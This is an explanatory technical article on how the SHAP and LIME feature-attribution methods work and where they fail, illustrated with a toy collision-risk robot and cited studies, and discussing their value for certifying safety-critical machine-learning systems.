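# SHAP and LIME in safety-critical AI: how they work, where they fail and what they can contribute to certification

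## What are SHAP and LIME, and what would a certifier want from them?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, published in 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both work on an already trained model and give each input a number for its part in the prediction. A doctor who sees a high risk score for a patient might learn from them that heart rate contributed a lot to the score and age very little. LIME calculates these numbers by fitting a simple model around the case being explained, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players.

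The methods matter for safety because machine learning is now used in medical devices, robots and vehicles, and someone has to decide whether each one is safe enough to use. Both methods are also popular. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 specialists in AI and certification and found SHAP in common use, largely because it is open source and easy to run. The specialists knew the criticisms of SHAP and doubted its reliability.

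### Trained models, and one small enough to read

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples well enough. The model's inputs are called features, such as a heart rate, a sensor reading or a patch of an image. Its output for one case is called a prediction. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses that word for every kind of output, including classifications, recommendations and an autonomous car's decision to stop at a red light.

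Programmers can read the rules that another programmer wrote in conventional software, but a large trained model has no comparable rules to read. Its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of weights acting together, and a single weight rarely means anything on its own. McDermid and colleagues point out that even a model people could inspect might be hard to follow, because its internal structure need not match the features a person would use. Some image classifiers change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for a human to see. A reviewer also cannot test every input, because just fifty yes-or-no features allow more than a quadrillion combinations.

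With two such features there are only four, which makes a useful example. Take a robot that works near people and computes a collision-risk score from whether a person is near and whether its load is heavy:

| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| No person near | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Person near | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The case to explain is the last one, with a person near and a heavy load. Its score is 0.8, which is 0.7 above the score with no person and a light load. A person alone raises the score by 0.4 and a heavy load alone raises it by 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present. A method that reports one number per feature has to divide that 0.2 between the two features, and the table does not determine how.

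### Explaining a model or choosing a readable one

SHAP and LIME are post-hoc explanation methods, which means they are separate from the model and are applied after training to explain what it did. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a small linear model. The robot's table is interpretable in this sense because anyone can look up the answer and see what would change it.

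The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that an explanation which matched a model perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any real explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. This argument applies most strongly to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A list of scores for one prediction has a more modest aim, but Rudin objected that it can leave out so much that it explains very little. She showed two essentially identical heat maps for one photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

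Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The evidence is mixed. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) compared six kinds of model for predicting when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which is usually considered readable, scored 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, but a plainer neural network, just as opaque, scored only 0.784. The best model was therefore opaque, and led by a wide margin, though opacity alone did not make a model more accurate. Rudin might answer that a single comparison on fixed data doesn't measure the main benefit of a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures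 in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the results and then repairing the data.

Whether a model is interpretable also depends on its size. Jia and colleagues caution that a nominally readable model becomes unreadable once it has more features than a person can keep track of.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the robot's 0.8, while a global explanation summarises the model over all its cases. The two can differ even in the toy model, where a heavy load adds 0.1 to the score when nobody is near and 0.3 when somebody is. A single overall figure for the effect of load would be wrong in both situations. SHAP and LIME are local methods, although analysts often average their scores over many cases to get a global explanation.

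### Faithful, plausible and stable

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to an expert in the field. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for often conflating the two. Suppose an explanation of the robot's 0.8 score gave all the credit to the person and none to the load. Many safety engineers would find it plausible, because the robot must not hit people. But it would be unfaithful, because swapping the heavy load for a light one drops the score to 0.5.

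A well-known experiment produced the same thing in real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed whatever the networks had learned. The heat maps from some explanation methods changed, but those from a method called Guided Backpropagation did not, and still traced the objects in the picture. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. The maps would have looked sensible to a viewer, but they carried no information about what the network had learned. The test did not include LIME or SHAP.

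In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A watermark appeared mostly on dogs in one version of the training images, equally on both animals in another, and on neither in a third. All five explanation methods they tried, including a variant of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the watermark in test images, whichever version the network was trained on. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use watermarks as a shortcut. The result doesn't prove the explanations unfaithful, because a network can react to a watermark that played no part in what it learned.

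The confusion is especially easy with medical images, because the expert already knows where the model should look. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, notes that a heat map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something elsewhere in the image. According to *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), earlier researchers showed that in one widely used set of brain scans, information from outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type. On those scans, a map centred on the tumour would satisfy a radiologist whether or not the classifier used the tumour.

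Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argued that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation.

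Stability is how little an explanation changes across repeated runs, near-identical inputs or retrained versions of the model. It bears on faithfulness because if two similar patients get similar predictions, very different explanations for them are unlikely to both be right. But a stable explanation may still be worthless. The Guided Backpropagation maps, for example, were flawed because they stayed almost the same when they should have changed.

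Each of these properties is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful, and proposed asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. That question is more useful to a certifier than whether SHAP or LIME "works".

### What certification normally rests on

Safety engineers had established ways of checking products long before machine learning. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements, according to the definition that the US standards agency NIST takes from the international standard ISO 9000. If the robot's specification requires a score of at least 0.6 whenever a person is near, the table fails verification because the score with a light load is only 0.5.

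NIST ties *validation* to the requirements of a specific intended use, so a robot could meet every written requirement and still fail validation if those requirements do not suit the place where it works. For example, 0.6 may be the wrong threshold for a busy warehouse, or the score may also need to depend on the robot's speed.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry adds that the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

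Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements, according to ISO's *conformity assessment* page. For medical devices, it takes the form of clearance, approval or conformity assessment. Fresz and colleagues outline the process under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform a safety function. The developer identifies dangerous situations and rates their risk. For the worst ones, the developer must use additional methods to avoid systematic errors and show that random faults stay below a maximum probability. An independent body then checks the work against the standard.

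All of this is harder with a learned model, because usually nobody has written down what it should do. The ventilator project of Jia and colleagues had a safety requirement, roughly that the prediction of readiness should be timely, but it did not say which combinations of breathing, blood pressure and alertness make a patient ready. The network derived its own rule from data on past patients, so verifiers have little to check it against except error rates on test data. Validation is also harder, because developers often take human performance as the standard, and doctors differ from one another, vary from day to day and may disagree about the best treatment.

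The difficulty also affects the safety case, which has to justify relying on a component whose workings nobody can inspect. Limiting random faults does not help much either, because a trained model's mistakes are mostly systematic, so an input that produces a wrong answer once will produce it again. The certifier depends on complete and correct information about the product, but has to judge a part that its developers cannot fully describe.

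Test results can hide differences that a regulator would want to know about. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks for the ventilator task, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%, and then applied DeepLIFT, a relative of SHAP that also scores each feature. The patient's age and gender had almost no importance in the first network and noticeably more in the second. The researchers did not conclude that the first network was fairer, since removing a sensitive feature does not reliably remove bias. But if the scores were faithful, they gave a reason to investigate fairness that the accuracy figures did not.

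### Three proposed uses

The least demanding proposal is to use the scores to find faults during development. If SHAP or LIME gives a high score to the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a pneumonia classifier may be relying on that label. The score doesn't have to be right, because the developer can check by removing the label and running the model again.

A second proposal is to inform the person who uses the system. A clinician sees the prediction with its scores or heat map and decides whether to act on it. A plausible explanation is a hazard here, because the clinician has no time for experiments and can judge it only by whether it looks right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on two chest X-ray classifiers in the United States and Vietnam. How well a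 heat map concentrated on the chest gave little or no indication of whether a positive finding was correct, except for one classifier at the Vietnamese site.

The most ambitious proposal is to use the scores as evidence for approval. *Explainable AI* (2026) describes explainability as a possible "pathway to formal certification and auditing" because the methods can show whether a system relies on physically meaningful features. Gigiu's *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) sets out how this might work in British hospitals. SHAP summaries of the whole model would go into the hazard log, which records identified dangers and their controls. SHAP or LIME explanations of single cases would help verify that the model's reasoning fits clinical expectations. Gigiu illustrated the scheme with a simulated sepsis alarm, but it has not had a field trial. The specialists whom Fresz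 and colleagues interviewed saw value in using explanations to expose biases and failures during development, but expected them to have little effect on certification, which needs comprehensive and correct information.

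## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around the case being explained. The surrogate adds up one number per feature, and those numbers are the explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method and aimed for a surrogate that matches the original model near the case but may be wrong elsewhere. The explanation therefore depends on what counts as "near", which the user chooses or leaves to the software's default settings.

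### The algorithm

LIME explains a prediction in six steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that can each be on or off. For a text, the components are its words. In the original case, every component is on.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching random components off.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output. For a classifier, this is the probability of one class, such as "pneumonia".
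4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the weighted copies. It predicts the model's output as a constant plus one coefficient for each component that is on.
6. Report the largest coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the component pushed the output up, and a negative one means that it pushed the output down.

LIME doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it works on any model that the user can run a few thousand times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction from an image classifier took about ten minutes.

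In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L is the surrogate's misfit near the case and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ons and offs. The weight π shrinks exponentially with the squared distance D between the copy and the original case x:

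π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, only copies very similar to the case affect the fit, and when it is large, all copies count almost equally.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the complexity penalty to zero for up to K components and to infinity for more. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so they chose them with the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the chosen ones by least squares. According to its documentation, the current LIME software shows up to ten components by default for tabular and text data and fits them with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients slightly towards zero. A feature missing from the list may therefore still have some effect on the prediction.

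### Tables, text and images

The components depend on the kind of data, and so do the documented default settings:

| Data | Component | Altered copies | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | A range of values of one feature | 5,000 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Text | A word | 5,000 | 25 |
| Image | A patch of similar pixels | 1,000 | 0.25 |

For tables, the software splits each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. If a patient's heart rate is 95, the component might be "heart rate between 88 and 102". It is on in copies whose heart rate falls in that bin and off in the others. By default, then, a LIME coefficient compares the patient's bin with the other three. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) interprets the coefficient as the effect of raising a feature by one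 unit, which is right only if the user turns the bins off.

Salih and colleagues also point out that LIME treats features as independent. It may create a copy with an adult's height and a toddler's weight, and the model's output for this impossible patient affects the explanation.

For text, LIME switches a word off by deleting every occurrence of it. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain that the software multiplies text distances by 100, so the width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25 on the unscaled distances. By their formula, a copy that has lost half of its distinct words gets a weight of about 0.5, and one that has lost 90% gets about 0.02.

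Ribeiro and colleagues tried the text version of LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

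For images, Ribeiro and colleagues switched a patch off by turning it grey. When a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable. But they warned that patches cannot explain some models, such as one that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because no single patch is responsible for the label. Patches would also fail to explain a classifier that reacted to the overall brightness of an X-ray.

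*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists other versions of LIME for graphs, survival models and time series. Even for ordinary data, the defaults vary between programs. For example, one library from the DEEL research project defaults to 150 copies and a width of 45. If a developer reports only that "LIME" produced an explanation, an assessor doesn't have enough information to reproduce it.

### The robot example

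The robot's collision-risk score is small enough to do the calculation by hand. The case has a person near and a heavy load, so both components are on. There are only four possible copies, including the unaltered one, and each can be used once. Suppose that every changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by a factor a, between 0 and 1:

| Components on | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Person and heavy load | 0.8 | 1 |
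| Person only | 0.5 | a |
| Heavy load only | 0.2 | a |
| Neither | 0.1 | a² |

Without a complexity penalty, the best-fitting surrogate has these coefficients:

Person: 0.6 − 0.2a/(1 + a)

Load: 0.3 − 0.2a/(1 + a)

Each formula is a weighted average of two effects. A person adds 0.6 to the score when the load is heavy and 0.4 when it is light, and LIME gives these effects weights of 1 and *a*, respectively. It averages the load's two effects, 0.3 and 0.1, in the same way.

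| Factor a | Person | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Near 0 (only the closest copies matter) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The model is the same in every row, and none of the rows contains an error. With a = 1, the coefficients describe the average effect of each feature over all four situations. With a near 0, they describe what would happen if one feature changed and the other stayed as it is. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of neighbourhood. An assessor checking whether the load contributes at least 0.25 would conclude "no" from the first row and "yes" from the last.

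The coefficients don't have to add up to 0.7, the total difference between this case and the robot with no person and a light load. They add up to 0.7 when a = 1, but to about 0.9 when a is near 0, because each coefficient then includes the full extra 0.2 that requires both features.

### What the coefficients converge to

Real cases usually have too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME takes a random sample. Its coefficients therefore vary between runs, but they settle on fixed values with enough copies. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of copies is enough, but that number grows more than 16-fold with each additional component, and a narrower kernel raises it further. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer copies may be enough in practice.

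Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the fixed values for a slightly simplified LIME on tables. They applied it to models that were themselves linear, where the right answer is known. Each coefficient converges to the feature's true slope multiplied by another number, and features that the model does not use get a coefficient of zero. The formula can be rewritten as

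coefficient = slope × (average inside the bin − average outside it)

where both averages are of the feature's values in the weighted copies, and "the bin" is the one that contains the case.

However, the two averages can be equal for a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a model that used only two of its ten features, with slopes of 10 and −10. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave these two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they mattered equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to about zero. A user would have concluded that this feature was irrelevant, although the model depended on it as much as before.

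This exact failure does not occur in the standard software. A second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analyses the default version, which measures distance by counting the features whose bin has changed. All copies outside the case's bin are then equally far away on that feature, and for a linear model the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients.

The number of bins can still reduce a feature's coefficient to nearly zero. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the case being explained has the value 1. With four bins, the case falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5, while the other three bins average about −0.8. With five bins, it falls between −2 and 2, and the averages inside and outside that bin are both zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed from four bins to five in a similar example, all ten coefficients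 dropped to nearly zero.

For non-linear models, the kernel width also matters in the standard software. In a model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient, so a feature that had seemed to raise the prediction now seemed to lower it. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same with text, where the coefficient for the word "came" in one document was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width.

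Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tabular data, because the coefficients behave erratically at small ones, and they consider the default satisfactory. But the default neighbourhood is not very local. In their formula, each changed bin multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−1/(2σ²)), which corresponds to a in the robot example. With the documented default width for two columns, a is about 0.64, and the robot's coefficients are 0.52 and 0.22. The default width grows with the number of columns, so a copy in which every feature has changed has about 41% of the weight of an unaltered one, however many columns there are.

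A wide neighbourhood can be misleading when a model behaves differently in different regions of the input. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, trained a random forest on wave-shaped data and used LIME to explain a prediction where the wave was falling. A neighbourhood width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the model there. A width of 2 gave a slope of +0.64, which roughly described the whole wave but had the wrong sign for that prediction.

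In another of Kopper's tests, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Larger widths gave an average of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave unstable results. Kopper suggests using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. This is sensible, but the range of good widths shrank as the data became more complicated, and Kopper could identify it only because the true slopes were known. A developer explaining a medical classifier doesn't know the true slopes, but can at least repeat the explanation at several widths and report whether the main features keep their signs and order.

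### How to read the fit score

Along with the coefficients, the software calculates a fit score, R², which measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on the weighted copies. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant.

A low score is a useful warning that the model may be too non-linear, even close to the case, for any linear explanation to be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed showing users an estimate of the surrogate's faithfulness.

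A high score is harder to interpret. For the robot, R² is 0.967 when a = 1, 0.974 when a = 0.5 and almost 1 when a is near 0. All three scores look excellent, yet the load's coefficient is one and a half times as large when a is near 0 as when a = 1. R² can't be used to tell which neighbourhood is right, and choosing the width with the best score would favour very narrow ones. Kopper explains that this is a bad rule because many different surrogates will fit extremely well if the neighbourhood contains little more than the case itself.

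A good overall fit can also hide errors at particular points. With a = 1, the robot's surrogate gives 0.75 for the case instead of 0.8. For a robot with no person near and a light load, it gives 0.05 instead of 0.1. The software also returns the surrogate's prediction for the case, so a developer can compare it with the model's. The two will often differ because, by default, all cases that fall into the same bins get the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores.

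*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) lists four sources of uncertainty in this kind of explanation: the limited number of artificial copies, the randomness of the sampling, the surrogate's imperfect fit and noise in the model's outputs. R² does not separate these sources or give a margin of error for any coefficient. It is also calculated entirely from the artificial copies, so if a patient's features are strongly correlated, a surrogate can get a high R² largely by matching the model on patients who could not exist.

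## How does SHAP explain a prediction?

SHAP treats a prediction as something the features produced together and uses a rule from game theory to give each feature a score for its share. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, which LIME cannot guarantee. But the rule requires the model's output when some features are missing, and a trained model normally has no such output, so the user or the software has to supply one. Different choices give different scores for the same model and case.

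### Shapley's rule

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a gain among the people who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In this example, the owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees. If the employees arrive one at a time, each arrival raises the profit by an amount that depends on who is already there. An employee's share is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival.

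For player i in a game with n players, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The value function v gives the gain that any set of players would produce without the others. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/3 when S contains both other players, and 1/6 for each S that contains only one of them. The second bracket is the increase in the gain when i joins S.

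The robot's collision-risk score has only two features, so there are two orders. The calculation starts from a robot with no person near and a light load, which scores 0.1, and ends at the case with a score of 0.8:

| Order | Person adds | Heavy load adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Load first | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The extra 0.2 that requires both features goes to whichever one comes second, so each gets half of it on average.

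Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, here 0.7.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. This allows software to explain a forest of decision trees one tree at a time.

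These properties determine how to divide the gain, but a SHAP score does not predict what will happen if one feature changes. A second robot might have a risk score of 0.1, plus 0.5 if a person is near, plus 0.2 if the load is heavy. It also scores 0.8 in this case, and its SHAP scores are also 0.5 and 0.2. But if the person walks away, its risk score falls by 0.5, while the original robot's falls by 0.6.

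### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the gain. They observed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction as a constant plus a score for each feature present. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only those using Shapley's shares have all three of the following properties. *Local accuracy* means that the constant and the scores add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature scores zero. *Consistency* means that if a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score in the first model is at least as high as in the second.

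LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. When all copies of the robot case counted equally, LIME also gave coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, but its surrogate predicted 0.75 for the case, while SHAP's constant and scores add up to exactly 0.8. The coefficients match SHAP's scores because there are only two features. With three or more, the two methods generally disagree.

Lundberg and Lee also reported user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than earlier methods did. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

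The uniqueness proof takes the value function as given. In the company, the profit of each group is a fact that the owner could look up. But a model that predicts from heart rate, blood pressure and age usually has no output for heart rate alone. Lundberg and Lee defined the missing quantity as the model's average output over all cases that share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

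Here f is the model, x is the case and x_S is the part of the case that counts as known. This average is hard to estimate, so the software uses a simpler one. It keeps the known features at the case's values, copies the others from a set of background cases, runs the model on each mixture and averages the outputs. This treats the known and unknown features as independent. An absent feature therefore takes typical values, and the background data determine what is typical.

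### The choice of background

The robot shows how much depends on this choice:

| Background | Average score | Person | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person, light load | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Person near, light load | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Half of each | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four situations equally | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.125 |

The model is the same in every row and all the scores are exact, but the rows compare the robot with different backgrounds. The scores in the first row explain why this robot is at more risk than one that is alone with a light load. Those in the second explain why it is at more risk than other robots that also have a person nearby but carry a light load, so the person scores zero. In a medical example from Chen and colleagues, the background consists of older men. The scores then explain why one older man's risk of death differs from that of other older men, so his sex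 cannot contribute anything.

An unsuitable background can hide the feature an assessor is looking for. Suppose the pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's label. If every background image comes from the same hospital as the patient's image, replacing the label changes nothing, so the label's score is zero however heavily the classifier relies on it.

A background with one case is the simplest choice, but it can produce odd results. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the replacement value for each. If the code for male is 0, being male scores zero. If the developer swaps the codes and adjusts the model to give identical predictions, the same man's gender scores −10. Using average values instead avoids this problem but creates a person who is half male and half female. With images, areas that match the replacement value always score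 zero. If that value is black, the black parts of a chest X-ray score zero even when the darkness is a sign of disease, as in a collapsed lung.

Analysts therefore usually average over many background cases. The official SHAP tutorials often use 100 (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). Some analysts summarise the data with a few cluster centres instead, which is faster. Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background defines a different value function, so using cluster centres changes the quantity SHAP estimates, not only its precision. Even two random samples of 100 cases from the same data can give noticeably different scores.

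### Estimating the scores

The full formula requires the value of every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Thirty features give more than a billion sets, and for each set the software has to run the model once per background case. Even ten features, which give 1,024 sets, can take a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions with that many sets and 100 background cases.

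**Permutation sampling** follows the definition but uses only some of the orders. The software picks a random order, starts from a background case and switches the features one at a time to the values of the case being explained. It credits each feature with the change in the output when that feature switches. It then repeats this with other orders and averages the results. Each pass gives a contribution for every feature, and the contributions always add up to the right total. The individual scores vary randomly from run to run but are correct on average.

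**KernelSHAP** fits a weighted linear surrogate to altered copies of the case, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley's shares. Lundberg and Lee derived the weight of a copy that keeps s of the n features:

π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Unlike LIME's weights, these are symmetrical. A copy that has lost nearly everything counts as much as one that has lost almost nothing, so SHAP does not describe a small neighbourhood around the case.

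The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. For the robot, the constant must be 0.1 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.7. In the two remaining copies, a person alone has an effect of 0.4 and a load alone has an effect of 0.1, which add up to only 0.5. The best fit splits the missing 0.2 evenly, giving coefficients of 0.5 for the person and 0.2 for the load, the same values as averaging over the orders.

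With many features, KernelSHAP can use only a sample of the sets. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improved how it chooses them by using leverage scores, which measure how much one row of data can influence a regression. Musco and Witter proved that in KernelSHAP's regression, all sets of the same size have the same leverage score, and the scores add up to the same total for every size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size. KernelSHAP picks very small and very large sets more often than mid-sized ones. With ten features, it draws sets of one feature almost three times as often as sets of five.

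Leverage SHAP guarantees its accuracy with a number of model runs roughly proportional to n log n, instead of 2ⁿ. On eight datasets, its error was on average about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software. Musco and Witter note that later research proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too. All regression-based estimators became less accurate when a sum of separate effects fitted the model poorly.

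No single sampling method is best. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set of features with the set of all remaining features converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, estimating each feature's contribution separately and spending more model runs on the features whose effects varied most worked better.

**TreeSHAP** avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Its two versions can give different scores. The interventional version calculates exact scores for a chosen background, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background cases. The path-dependent version has no separate background. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. This approximates the average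 prediction over cases that share the known features, but the approximation can be poor.

**DeepSHAP** is for neural networks. It calculates scores for the network's simple components and passes them back from the output to the inputs, as DeepLIFT does. This is much faster than running the network on thousands of altered copies of the input, but the result is approximate because DeepSHAP treats non-linear components as if they were linear.

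| Method | Models | Cost | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | Any | Doubles with each feature | Exact |
| Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | Any | Depends on the number of samples | Random error that shrinks with more samples |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Trees | Grows with tree size and background | Exact |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees | Grows with leaves × depth² | Repeatable but approximate |
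| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Grows with network size and background | Repeatable but approximate |

"Exact" here means only that the scores match the formula for the chosen value function, so a better estimator cannot correct for unsuitable background data. DeepSHAP can give the same wrong score every time, so repeatable scores are not necessarily accurate.

### Correlated features

The simpler value function combines the case's known feature values with background values for the rest. If the features are correlated, some of these combinations are impossible, as are some of LIME's altered copies. The original definition avoids this by averaging only over cases that fit the known values, but it has a different problem.

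Suppose a robot has two proximity sensors, A and B, that always agree and detect a person half of the time. A model reads only sensor A and outputs 1 for "person" and 0 for "no person". When both sensors detect a person, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The simpler method gives sensor A the whole 0.5 and sensor B nothing. The original definition gives each sensor 0.25, even though the model never reads sensor B, because sensor B's reading is enough to infer sensor A's and therefore the output.

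This example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Researchers call the simpler scores *marginal* or *interventional* and the others *conditional* or *observational*. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, so researchers could disagree about which of the two was wrong.

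Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, attributed the problem to KernelSHAP's approximation. They warned that KernelSHAP may give a completely wrong answer when features are highly dependent, and they developed several ways to estimate the conditional averages. In a test with a linear model and three normally distributed features, all their methods were more accurate than KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error against the true conditional scores, so the test shows that KernelSHAP estimates those scores poorly, but not whether those scores are the right way to explain a prediction.

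Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average, used as an approximation to the conditional average, was the correct choice, and that estimating the conditional average more accurately makes SHAP worse. In their view, a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships between heart rate and blood pressure in the patient. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they would normally be, which is what the marginal average does.

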